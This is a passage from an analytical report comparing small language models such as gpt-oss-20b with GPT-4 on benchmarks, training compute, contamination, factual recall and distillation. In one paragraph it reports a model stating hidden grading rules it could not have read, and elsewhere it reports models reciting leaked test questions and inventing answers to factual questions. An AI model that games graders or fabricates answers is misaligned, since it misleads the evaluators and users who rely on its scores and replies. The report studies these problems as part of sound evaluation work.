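The small model, gpt-oss-20b, beats GPT-4 most clearly in science. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing yields 25 percent. GPT-4 scored 36 percent, while gpt-oss-20b scored 57 percent even at low effort. Epoch AI tested GPT-4 and OpenAI tested gpt-oss-20b, but small differences in procedure are unlikely to account for a gap of 21 points.

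The two models have no mathematics test in common, but there is little doubt that gpt-oss-20b is better than GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12, well below the usual cutoff for American students to qualify for the next exam, the AIME. At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b solves more than 90% of AIME problems.

The small model also beats GPT-4 by a wide margin at programming. Its Codeforces rating is almost 1,000 points higher than GPT-4's at low effort and more than 1,800 points higher at high effort. OpenAI calculated the newer ratings on a held-out set of problems, so the scales may not match exactly, but the gap is too wide for that to matter. The earlier warning about specialisation applies most to these subjects, because OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b on text with a focus on science, mathematics and coding, and then on problems from the same fields.

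MMLU is a better test of breadth, and GPT-4 scores slightly higher on it than gpt-oss-20b. The gap is 1.1 points when gpt-oss-20b runs at high reasoning effort, which is close enough to count as a tie, but it grows to a clear 6 points at low effort. OpenAI attributes gpt-oss-20b's weakness on knowledge-heavy questions to its size. The model's recall of individual facts is much worse than its MMLU score suggests. GPT-4 is also better at any task that involves a picture, because gpt-oss-20b takes only text.

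HealthBench, which tests models on realistic conversations with patients and doctors, allows an indirect comparison. gpt-oss-20b scored 42.5 on it at high effort, while GPT-4o scored 32.0. The original GPT-4 would probably have scored below gpt-oss-20b too, because GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, is 3 points above it on the ECI. On a subset of HealthBench that several doctors had checked, gpt-oss-20b scored lower than GPT-4o, with 82.6 to 88.7.

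### Agentic tasks and combined scores

GPT-4 was poor at agentic work. Epoch AI lists its time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, as 5 minutes 22 seconds, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. The small model's results on software repair and customer service suggest that it can do considerably more. Extra effort doesn't always improve its results, though. On the airline part of Tau-bench, its score rose from 32.0 percent at low effort to 42.6 percent at medium, then fell to 38.0 percent at high.

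The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis scores both models on one combined index. Its page *gpt-oss-20b* gives that model 9 points at high effort and an estimated 10 at low effort. Its Japanese-language profile of GPT-4, *GPT-4の知能、性能、料金の分析*, gives GPT-4 an estimated 7 on the same version of the index. Four of the ten tests in this version are agentic, and others involve long documents or research-level physics. The small model leads by only 2 or 3 points, and that margin is not very precise, since GPT-4's score is an estimate and the small model scores higher at low effort than at high effort.

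An older version of the index showed a much bigger difference. In late 2025 GPT-4 scored 21.5, while gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next both scored above 50. Older versions gave more weight to exam questions, mathematics and short programming problems, where the small models are strongest. The current tests are so hard that GPT-4 and gpt-oss-20b both score near the bottom of the scale, which makes the difference between them look smaller. Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025) gave gpt-oss-20b a score of 48 at its release, but the same model scores 9 on the current version.

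Measured scores also depend on the company that hosts the model. One tester ran gpt-oss-20b on a set of unusual machine-learning problems and got 30.0 percent with one choice of hosting companies and 35.9 percent with another. A difference that large could reverse the result on MMLU or the current combined index, but not on GPQA or Codeforces.

On balance, gpt-oss-20b is better than GPT-4 at text-based reasoning and probably at agentic work, with a sixty-seventh of the training compute. GPT-4 is still the broader model. A user would have good reason to choose gpt-oss-20b for programming or mathematics, but not for questions about obscure facts or help with a photograph.

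### What changed between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Epoch AI compared gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 on MMLU, treating their training compute as equal. GPT-3 had answered about 44 percent of the questions correctly, and gpt-oss-20b answered up to 85 percent. Epoch AI then estimated how much extra compute would have produced the same gain, using the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. Averaged over the years between the two models, the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of about 2 to 5 per year.

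The models appeared 5.2 years apart, so this range compounds to a total saving of between 37-fold (2 to the power 5.2) and 4,300-fold (5 to the power 5.2). A simpler calculation gives a result near the lower end. OpenAI used 67 times GPT-3's compute to reach 86.4 percent with GPT-4, and gpt-oss-20b came within about a point of that score without the extra compute. Treating the scores as equal gives

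67^(1/5.2) ≈ 2.2 times a year.

The true saving since GPT-3 is probably larger, because GPT-4 already used better methods than GPT-3.

Starting from GPT-4 gives a faster rate. If the MMLU scores again count as equal, the compute needed fell 67-fold in the 29 months between March 2023 and August 2025, or about 5.7-fold a year. If gpt-oss-20b instead used 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP, the reduction is 43-fold, or about 4.7-fold a year.

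MMLU is poorly suited to calculations like these. The best score Epoch AI lists is 88 percent, so gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4 are both close to the practical ceiling, where a large difference in ability may change the score by only a point or two. gpt-oss-20b also reached 85 percent by reasoning at length, whereas Epoch AI derived the link between compute and scores from models that don't reason this way. At low reasoning effort it scores 80.4 percent, and the calculated saving would be smaller. Epoch AI uses the comparison only as an example consistent with its wider view that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls severalfold each year.

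### Small models from 2026

Small models released since then are much stronger, but their training compute is harder to establish. Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, about twice as high as gpt-oss-20b. The usual estimate of training compute, 6 times the active parameters times the tokens, doesn't fit some new designs and would be too low for this one. The model is a looped transformer, meaning that each token passes through some of the same layers more than once, and each extra pass takes another 6 FLOP per parameter in those layers.

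Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash is a more useful case because its compute can be bounded. It came out in February 2026 with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. On the version of the ECI used above, it scores 144.1, 18 points more than the original GPT-4. It also scores higher than GPT-4.5 (137.6), which OpenAI trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Qwen 3.5 Flash has 3 billion active parameters, so GPT-3's compute would be enough to train it on 17.5 trillion tokens. Alibaba used about 36 trillion for its previous generation, Qwen3. Training Qwen 3.5 Flash on that many would take 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP before post-training, about twice GPT-3's compute. So the model probably used more compute than GPT-3.

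The model would very likely still beat GPT-4 within the budget. Suppose that Alibaba used as many as 100 trillion tokens, or 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the steeper of the two slopes used for Phi-4, cutting that to GPT-3's level would lower the score by about 7 points to 137, which is 11 points above GPT-4. Those slopes come from models that don't reason at length, but Alibaba's own models suggest that the loss might be even smaller. Qwen 3.5 Plus has 17 billion active parameters, nearly six times as many as this model, and scores only 3 points higher.

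At the steeper slope, the 18-point lead would disappear entirely only if Alibaba had trained Qwen 3.5 Flash with more than 90 times GPT-3's compute. That is more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4, and using it on a model of this size would take over 1,600 trillion tokens of text.

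## Checking what the higher scores show

Qwen 3.5 Flash outscores GPT-4, and gpt-oss-20b outscores it in science and programming, regardless of how much compute was used to train them, but problems with the tests might explain these leads. A model can score well because it trained on the questions, or because its developer prepared it for one style of test. Many popular tests also reward reasoning more than memory for facts, and scores rarely reflect how much a model writes before it answers.

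### Leaked questions

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the science test GPQA came out in late 2023, so only newer models could have trained on its questions. That could raise their scores even if their training methods were no better. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) considers such leaks likely even when developers act in good faith. Outsiders can rarely search the training data for the questions because, as *Test of Time* (2025) points out, most leading developers keep that data private. Researchers instead rewrite the questions and see whether the score drops, or compare scores on questions published before and after a model's training data ends.

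gpt-oss-20b can be compared on problems from before and after its knowledge cutoff, which OpenAI gives as June 2024, between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME mathematics exam. At high reasoning effort, the model solved 92.1 percent of the older problems and 91.7 percent of the newer ones. The drop was larger at medium effort (80.0 to 72.1) and at low effort (42.1 to 37.1). Each edition has 30 problems, so even the largest drop amounts to two or three problems, and one year's exam can simply be harder than another's. Post-training may have used problems from after the cutoff, so the check isn't conclusive, but leaked 2024 questions can't explain much of the score.

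Some recent models would fare much worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models from Chinese companies on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the official answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval this way, 80 percent of GSM8K and 35 percent of GPQA. The researchers then recalculated every score with the leaked questions marked wrong.

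| Base model | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The correction is harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them, but it also misses any question that a model trained on and didn't recite word for word. The difference between developers matters more than any single figure, since leaked questions made up almost none of one developer's score and a fifth of another's. OpenAI hasn't released the base model behind gpt-oss-20b, so nobody outside the company can run the same test on it.

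A fine-tuning experiment gives a rough idea of how much a deliberate leak could add. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3 percent on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5 percent for the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples. Training on 1.2 million clean examples brought the average to 61.2 percent, so enough clean data helped more than the leak. A leak worth 11 points would explain about half of gpt-oss-20b's 21-point lead over GPT-4 on GPQA at low effort, and less than a third of its 35-point lead at high effort.

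### Training for the test

A developer can also raise a score without using any test questions, by training on imitations of them or in the format that the grader rewards. This can happen unintentionally. *Measuring what Matters* explains that when many teams compete on one benchmark, they end up with techniques that suit that benchmark in particular.

The best check is to change the tasks. A test called MaxxBench takes 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark and alters the requirements or the starting code, for instance by insisting on lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 percent on the original tasks to 62.5 percent on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 83.8 to 68.0. Some of the drop may be because the changes made the tasks harder. Even so, a lead of less than about 15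 points on a famous programming benchmark deserves suspicion.

They also found Kimi K3.1 Pro listing rules that it could not have read in the task. One task was to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, with no vocal ranges given. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave all four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. It stated such hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for the previous version.

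Small models also score well on at least one less familiar test. *BeyondBench* (2025) is a set of reasoning problems designed to resist contamination. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about 3 billion active parameters, scored 69.0 percent overall, with 88 percent on the easy problems and 44 percent on the hard ones. Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token, scored 68.1 percent. If Alibaba trained both on its usual 36 trillion tokens for that generation, the smaller model took about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP and the larger one about 6.9 × 10²⁴, a third of GPT-4's compute. On that assumption, the smaller model matched the larger one with about a tenth of the compute, on problems that neither is likely to have practised. Larger models may have helped to train the smaller one, which is a separate objection.

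Blind votes are another check. Users put a question of their own to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. Developers can't prepare for the exact questions, but they can still train models to use the tone and layout that voters like.

### Why small models know fewer facts

A model can work out the answer to an algebra problem, but it can't work out the year in which a town was founded. It has to store that fact in its parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much fits. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and trained small models on the biographies. Because they had chosen every detail at random, they could count the information exactly. Picking one university out of 300 takes log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits. The five details together take about 47 bits:

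log₂(67,200 dates) + log₂(200 cities) + log₂(300 universities) + log₂(100 subjects) + log₂(263 employers) ≈ 47.

With enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and designs, so each invented person took up about 23 parameters. At that rate, gpt-oss-20b, which has 20.9 billion parameters in total, could hold about 42 billion bits, and GPT-4, which is rumoured to have 1.8 trillion parameters, could hold 3.6 trillion bits.

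Those are upper limits, and real models will usually store less. Allen-Zhu and Li had to show the model each fact about 1,000 times to reach 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, it stored 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts at 100 exposures fell by another factor of 20, although labelling the useful text with its source recovered most of the loss. Compressing a trained model's parameters to 4 bits each cut its capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. OpenAI stores most of gpt-oss-20b's parameters at about that precision, but it post-trained the model in that form, which may have reduced the loss of capacity.

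Total size matters more than active size for capacity. An ordinary model had only 1.3 times the capacity of a mixture-of-experts model that had the same total size but used 8.8 percent of its parameters for each token.

### Measuring recall

OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b, without web access, correctly answered 6.7 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, and got 91.4 percent wrong. It almost never declined to answer. OpenAI's larger o4-mini got 23.4 percent right and 75.0 percent wrong.

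*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026; not Allen-Zhu's co-author) includes a direct comparison with GPT-4. Li asked 201 models 1,400 questions, ranging from the capital of Norway to the founding year of Eliot, Maine, and sorted the questions into seven levels of obscurity. Level 5 consists of facts that a trillion-parameter model recalled and a 235-billion-parameter model didn't.

| Model | Total parameters | Correct, all levels | Correct, level 5 | Wrong, level 5 |
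|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion (rumoured) | 68.6% | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | unpublished | 62.2% | 48% | 25% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 80 billion | 56.4% | 22% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 35 billion | 54.8% | 22% | 65% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 43.5% | 7% | 89% |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 43.2% | 10% | 78% |

Every small model in the table scores below both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The wrong answers are a bigger practical problem than the missing ones. When GPT-4 lacked a fact, it mostly gave no answer, while gpt-oss-20b nearly always gave a made-up one. Level 5 is somewhat unfair to Alibaba's models because the 235-billion-parameter model that failed those questions was also Alibaba's, but that can't explain the results for gpt-oss-20b or Phi-4.

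Newer methods have barely improved factual recall. Among 100 downloadable models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no significant improvement in recall at a given size. SimpleQA scores were also flat, though only ten models had published one. Reasoning before answering raised recall by only 2.3 points on average. By contrast, GPQA scores at a given size rose by about 2 points a month.

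Li used AI agents to produce the first version of the study in about four days. A reanalysis, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, flagged 9 percent of the questions as ambiguous or wrong and showed that Li's headline estimates of the size of secret models depended heavily on a scoring choice. The finding that recall at a fixed model size has not improved held in every test in the reanalysis, including comparisons within one developer's models. Li has since removed 89 flawed questions and changed the scoring, and the figures above come from the revised version.

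Li's fitted line also gives a rough idea of the size needed to match GPT-4's recall:

share correct ≈ 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(total parameters in billions).

Setting the left side to 0.686 gives about 620 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, scored 68.8 percent. Individual models can fall far from the line. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 74.8 percent with only 284 billion. The arithmetic allows a model with 620 billion parameters to be trained on GPT-3's compute, since a mixture-of-experts model of that size could have just 3 billion active. But it would use only 0.5 percent of its parameters per token, far less than the 8.8 percent that Allen-Zhu and Li tested.

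### How much search helps

A small model doesn't need to remember a fact it can look up. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to use a browser and says that browsing tends to reduce made-up answers, but it tested the model on SimpleQA only without the browser. At high reasoning effort, access to tools raised the model's score on HLE, a set of expert-level questions, from 10.9 to 17.3 percent. Its GPQA score rose by less than 3 points.

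Search probably removes most of GPT-4's advantage on questions about a single fact that is easy to find online. It helps less when the model must identify an obscure fact as relevant before searching for it, or when the question draws on dozens of facts at once. A model that rarely answers "I don't know" may also fail to search when it should. GPT-4 could also use a search tool, so the comparison would then be between two systems with tools. Search makes the small model more useful, but it doesn't show that the training run produced a model with more knowledge.

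### Compute per answer

The small model also gets to write much more. At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a 10,000-token answer from gpt-oss-20b, most of it reasoning that the user may never read, takes

2 × (3.6 × 10⁹) × 10,000 ≈ 7 × 10¹³ FLOP.

GPT-4, with its rumoured 280 billion active parameters, would write a direct 300-token answer for

2 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × 300 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

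GPT-4 has 78 times as many active parameters as the small model, so the small model uses less than half as much inference compute even though it writes 33 times as many tokens. It would use more than GPT-4 if it wrote more than 78 tokens for each of GPT-4's.

That rule leaves out attention, which takes more compute as the text grows. Half of gpt-oss-20b's 24 layers compare each new token with every earlier one. Based on the layer sizes OpenAI published, this adds about 200,000 FLOP per new token for each earlier token. This extra compute is small at 10,000 tokens but lowers the break-even point for very long answers.

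| Length of GPT-4's answer | Break-even length for gpt-oss-20b, parameters only | Break-even length with attention |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1,600 tokens | 1,500 tokens |
| 300 tokens | 23,000 tokens | 19,000 tokens |
| 1,000 tokens | 78,000 tokens | 47,000 tokens |

At high effort, gpt-oss-20b averages more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per AIME problem, which takes slightly more compute than GPT-4 would use for a 300-token solution. It also uses more compute than GPT-4 when it spends a few thousand tokens on a question GPT-4 could answer in one line. Most of its wins over GPT-4 don't depend on responses that long. On BeyondBench, the similar-sized Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged about 4,700 tokens per answer. But users wait longer for 10,000 tokens than for 300, and the price isn't necessarily proportional to the FLOP count.

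In an online exchange about how quickly small models catch up, a critic objected that training compute no longer tracks cost for reasoning models, because a developer can spend less on training and leave whoever runs the model to pay more. The analyst who had estimated the speed of catch-up replied that a task usually costs so little in absolute terms that what matters is whether a model can do it at all. One study estimated that using a language model to develop a working software exploit cost about $24. The critic answered that costs do matter for the hardest tasks that people now pay AI to do.

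The reply is convincing for a comparison with GPT-4. Training gpt-oss-20b took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP less than training GPT-4. Even if each of the small model's answers used 10¹⁴ FLOP more than GPT-4's, it would take 200 billion answers to use up that difference. A company serving hundreds of millions of people could reach that number, but a small group that wants the capability for its own use would not. The critic's point is stronger for agents that work for hours on one task, where the model may write millions of tokens.

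### Which wins survive

The lead in competition mathematics is the most secure, because the score barely fell on an exam held after the model's knowledge cutoff. The lead in programming contests is nearly as secure, because the Codeforces gap is so wide and OpenAI used held-out problems. In science, gpt-oss-20b's low-effort GPQA score would still be 41 percent to GPT-4's 36 if it fell by 16 points, the worst drop on the altered programming tasks. The agentic lead is probably real but less certain, because it is based on the kind of programming benchmarks on which newer models lost 13 to 16 points when the tasks changed.

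The near-ties are much weaker evidence. If leaked test questions added two or three points to the newer models' scores, correcting for that would put GPT-4 clearly ahead on MMLU. It would also erase the estimated lead of one to three points for a model trained with Phi-4's methods on GPT-3's compute. GPT-4 clearly leads on factual recall, and better training methods have done little to close that gap for models of a given size.

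## Accounting for help from larger models

The small models do seem to beat GPT-4 in mathematics, programming and science, but they may have needed more than GPT-3's compute to do it. Companies routinely use large models to write, rewrite and grade the text that small ones learn from, and the usual compute figures omit that work. The permissive version of the question allows this help, but the strict version also limits the larger models to GPT-3's compute, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Alibaba have not shown that their small models meet that condition. Help from larger models probably accounts for a good part of the small models' reasoning scores, but not for their whole lead over GPT-4.

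### How a larger model teaches a smaller one

In ordinary pre-training, the passage "she poured a cup of tea" makes "tea" more probable at its position and everything else less probable, including "coffee". In the original form of distillation, a larger model, called the teacher, reads the same passage and gives its own probabilities, perhaps 0.6 for "tea", 0.3 for "coffee" and almost nothing for "gravel". The smaller model, the student, then adjusts its parameters to reduce

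−Σ q(a) ln p(a),

where the sum runs over every possible next token a, q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. The student learns from one passage that "coffee" was a reasonable guess. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, count Google's Gemma and Gemini among the model families that distillation improved during pre-training, though they also cite a study in which it made models worse.

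A student can also train on text written by the teacher. This doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so anyone who can download the teacher or pay for its answers can do it. DeepSeek trained a family of smaller models this way, on about 800,000 samples prepared with its reasoning model R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Alibaba combined the two methods for six of its Qwen3 models. Its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a first phase in which the students trained on answers from teacher models. In the second phase, each student wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities at every token towards those of a larger Qwen3 model, so it was corrected on its own mistakes.

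In rewriting, a developer gives a model a web page and asks for the same content as a textbook passage, a list of questions and answers or a mathematics problem, so the facts still come from the source. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German-language model with 2.7 billion parameters, small enough for a phone. Its developers had Alibaba's Qwen3-8B rewrite 84 billion tokens of text with little educational value into 73 billion tokens. Test models trained only on the rewritten text did as well as models trained on text that was better to begin with. Microsoft went further with Phi-4 and had GPT-4o produce much of the training material. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts the compute for generating it at about 25 percent of Phi-4's pre-training compute.

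Finally, a large model can judge text without writing any. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) chose the web pages for *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* with a classifier that scores educational quality from 0 to 5, based on ratings by Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Alibaba used its 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to discard practice problems that were too easy, and later to score Qwen3's answers. This kind of help is hard to detect because the training text need not contain any of the larger model's words.

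### How much compute the help saves

The classic example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's 2018 language model BERT. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) made the model 40 percent smaller and kept 97 percent of its language-understanding performance. Epoch AI puts DistilBERT's training compute at 3 percent of BERT's, a 33-fold reduction. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because DistilBERT didn't quite match BERT, and a shorter run of ordinary training would also have kept much of BERT's score.

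*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a more direct comparison. DeepSeek trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-32B on R1's output. A second copy learned by reinforcement learning alone, attempting problems with checkable answers for more than 10,000 training steps.

| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
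| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled copy scored 13 points higher on average. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that Mistral ran a similar comparison with a 24-billion-parameter model and found a much smaller difference, 60.7 to 58.9. So how much a teacher helps varies a good deal, probably depending on how strong the teacher is and how well the direct training goes.

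Alibaba found that, for its small Qwen3 models, distillation gave better results than its full four-stage post-training and took a tenth of the chip time. That tenfold saving applies only to post-training. If distillation takes 1 percent of a run's compute, replacing it with a method that needs ten times as much compute would add 9 percent to the run's total.

These comparisons give a rough idea of what gpt-oss-20b would lose without a reasoning teacher, if it had one. Subtracting DeepSeek's 7-point difference from gpt-oss-20b's GPQA score leaves about 50 percent at low effort and 64 percent at high effort, still far above GPT-4's 36. Subtracting 26 points from its high-effort AIME 2024 score leaves 66 percent. Alibaba trained the base model in the comparison, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on about 18 trillion tokens, which took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 11 times GPT-3's compute. This weakens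 the estimate, because a weaker base model might gain less from reinforcement learning. The comparison also doesn't remove any help that larger models gave during pre-training.

### Charging the teacher to the student

DistilBERT's 3 percent becomes 103 percent if BERT's own training counts. Busbridge and colleagues write the full bill for distillation in pre-training as a sum of three terms, which with the usual approximations is

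6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T,

where N is the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the subscripts S and T stand for student and teacher. The first term pays for training the student, the second for running the teacher over the student's text, and the third for training the teacher. A company that already has the teacher can drop the third term. If it has also stored the teacher's probabilities from an earlier project, it can drop the second.

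Suppose a developer trains a student with 3 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The teacher is Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 22 billion active parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 4.75 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The teacher generates 800,000 worked answers, as many samples as DeepSeek used. Assuming each answer is 10,000 tokens long, they total 8 billion tokens. Generating them takes 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training the student on them takes another 1.4 × 10²⁰.

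| Teacher compute charged to the student | Total (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 × 10²³ | 0.86 |
| Writing the answers | 2.7 × 10²³ | 0.86 |
| Writing, plus the teacher's training shared among 100 students | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.01 |
| Writing, plus the teacher's training shared among 6 students | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 |
| Writing, plus all of the teacher's training | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 16 |

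Generating the teacher's answers takes too little compute to change the rounded total. If the teacher's training compute is divided among its students, it makes up most of each student's total until there are about 18 students, and that total stays above GPT-3's compute until there are about 107. Alibaba distilled six small models in that generation, so each would still be well above GPT-3's compute. Even with all of the teacher's training counted, one student and the teacher together used less than a quarter of GPT-4's compute.

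The result would be different if the teacher supplied probabilities for all 15 trillion pre-training tokens. Running the teacher over that much text would take 2 × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice GPT-3's compute, not including the compute used to train the teacher.

Busbridge and colleagues looked for the way to reach a low loss with the least compute under each method of counting the teacher's compute, using students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When the teacher's compute wasn't counted, distillation beat ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which rose with the size of the student. When the teacher's training was counted against a single student, ordinary training always did better. Beyond some point, a better teacher produced a worse student, because the student could no longer imitate it well. These results concern loss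 during pre-training, so they don't contradict DeepSeek's finding that teaching reasoning with worked answers takes little compute.

How much of a teacher model's compute to count depends on what the figure is for. A small laboratory deciding whether it can afford to train a model should count only the compute the teacher uses to write training data, because it can download the teacher itself. Someone asking what GPT-3's compute could have produced with no larger model in existence has to count the compute used to train the teacher as well. Published accounting rules support both approaches. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting teacher models, as draft European Commission guidelines do, but also recommends leaving out openly available resources. The strict version caps each model separately, so the teacher's compute doesn't have to be divided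 among its students. Qwen3-235B-A22B exceeds that cap by a factor of 15, however many students it has.

### Whether large models had to come first

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has argued in a remark quoted on Simon Willison's blog that "the models have to first get larger before they can get smaller". He says today's models are large because training makes them memorise the internet, which mixes examples of good thinking with huge numbers of facts. In his view, large models can separate the two by rewriting the training text into a better form. Each generation would then prepare better text for the next, until a model as small as GPT-2 could be strong by today's standards, though it would score slightly lower on MMLU because it wouldn't have memorised all the chemistry.

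That is close to what has happened. gpt-oss-20b reasons far better than GPT-4, but it scores slightly lower on MMLU and recalls facts poorly. Byrnes likewise proposes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of given quality keeps falling. As the largest models improve, the small ones that learn from them improve too.

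But the pattern doesn't show that the large models were necessary, since developers already had them and had good reason to use them. A better test is to vary the size of the model that does the rewriting and see whether the student performs worse.

### Small models can do the rewriting

Niklaus and colleagues ran this test with Google's Gemma 3 models, which rewrote web pages as mathematics problems with worked solutions. Each student then trained from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original. The table gives average scores on 12 benchmarks.

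| Student | 270M rewriter | 1B rewriter | 4B rewriter | 12B rewriter | 27B rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion parameters | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 6.2 billion parameters | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

The smallest rewriter was clearly too weak. Above 1 billion parameters, the rewriter's size made almost no difference, even for a student six times as large. The 1.2-billion-parameter student scored 13.77 after training on the best ordinary web dataset, so the gain from rewriting didn't depend on a large model. However, one complicated set of instructions worked better with a 4-billion-parameter rewriter. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), the data company DatologyAI found a similarly small difference. Students scored 49.2 percent after training on text from an 8-billion-parameter rewriter and 48.8 percent with a 3-billion-parameter one.

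Models can even improve by training on text rewritten by a model of their own size. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports this for models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, tested on questions about a small collection of documents. A rewriter with no more knowledge than the model being trained can still help, because it presents the same fact in several ways, which makes the model learn it more reliably.

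All these experiments were small, and the benefit may shrink as runs grow. The largest student in the Gemma test used about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a four-hundredth of GPT-3's compute. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) used models of 14 million to 600 million parameters to measure how many tokens of fresh text a rewritten token is worth, and fitted a formula for the most that rewriting can add to a collection of text. With 20 tokens of original text per parameter, the formula predicts that rewriting can add the equivalent of at most 18 times the original text for a 50-million-parameter model, but only 3 percent of it for a 7-billion-parameter model. For a 3-billion-parameter student with 15 trillion tokens, it predicts almost no gain.

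That is a long extrapolation, and Qin and colleagues asked only how much useful training data rewriting can produce from a collection of text when the goal is a lower loss on similar text. Turning an ordinary web page into a worked mathematics problem also changes what the student model practises, which can raise its test scores without making it much better at predicting web text.

Whether rewriting still helps at full scale matters little for the strict version. If it does, a small model can do it. A rewriter with 1 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to write a trillion tokens, less than 1 percent of GPT-3's compute. If it doesn't, a developer loses little by doing without it. *BeyondWeb* distinguishes rewriting from text that a large model composes from its own knowledge, such as GPT-4o's material for Phi-4. The generator must supply the knowledge for such text itself, so its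 size matters much more. Karpathy's argument is therefore weak for rewriting and stronger for new explanations and worked reasoning.

### Small helpers with large ancestors

A small rewriter may have learned from a large model. For example, Qwen3-8B, which prepared text for the German phone model, took 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 36 trillion tokens, 5.5 times the limit in the strict version, and Alibaba then distilled it from larger models. Google also uses distillation in the family that the Gemma rewriters come from. The web pages they rewrote had already passed the classifier based on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or 20 times GPT-3's compute. The rewriting experiments therefore show that a small model can do the rewriting, but not that it can do so without earlier help from larger models.

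Nanochat, Karpathy's openly documented program for training a small chatbot, trains on FineWeb-Edu, the web collection that the same classifier selected. Byrnes notes that nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests at a six-hundredth of the cost, and guesses that better data contributes a factor of 8 to that saving. Because of the classifier, nanochat did not succeed without a teacher, so it fails the strict version too.

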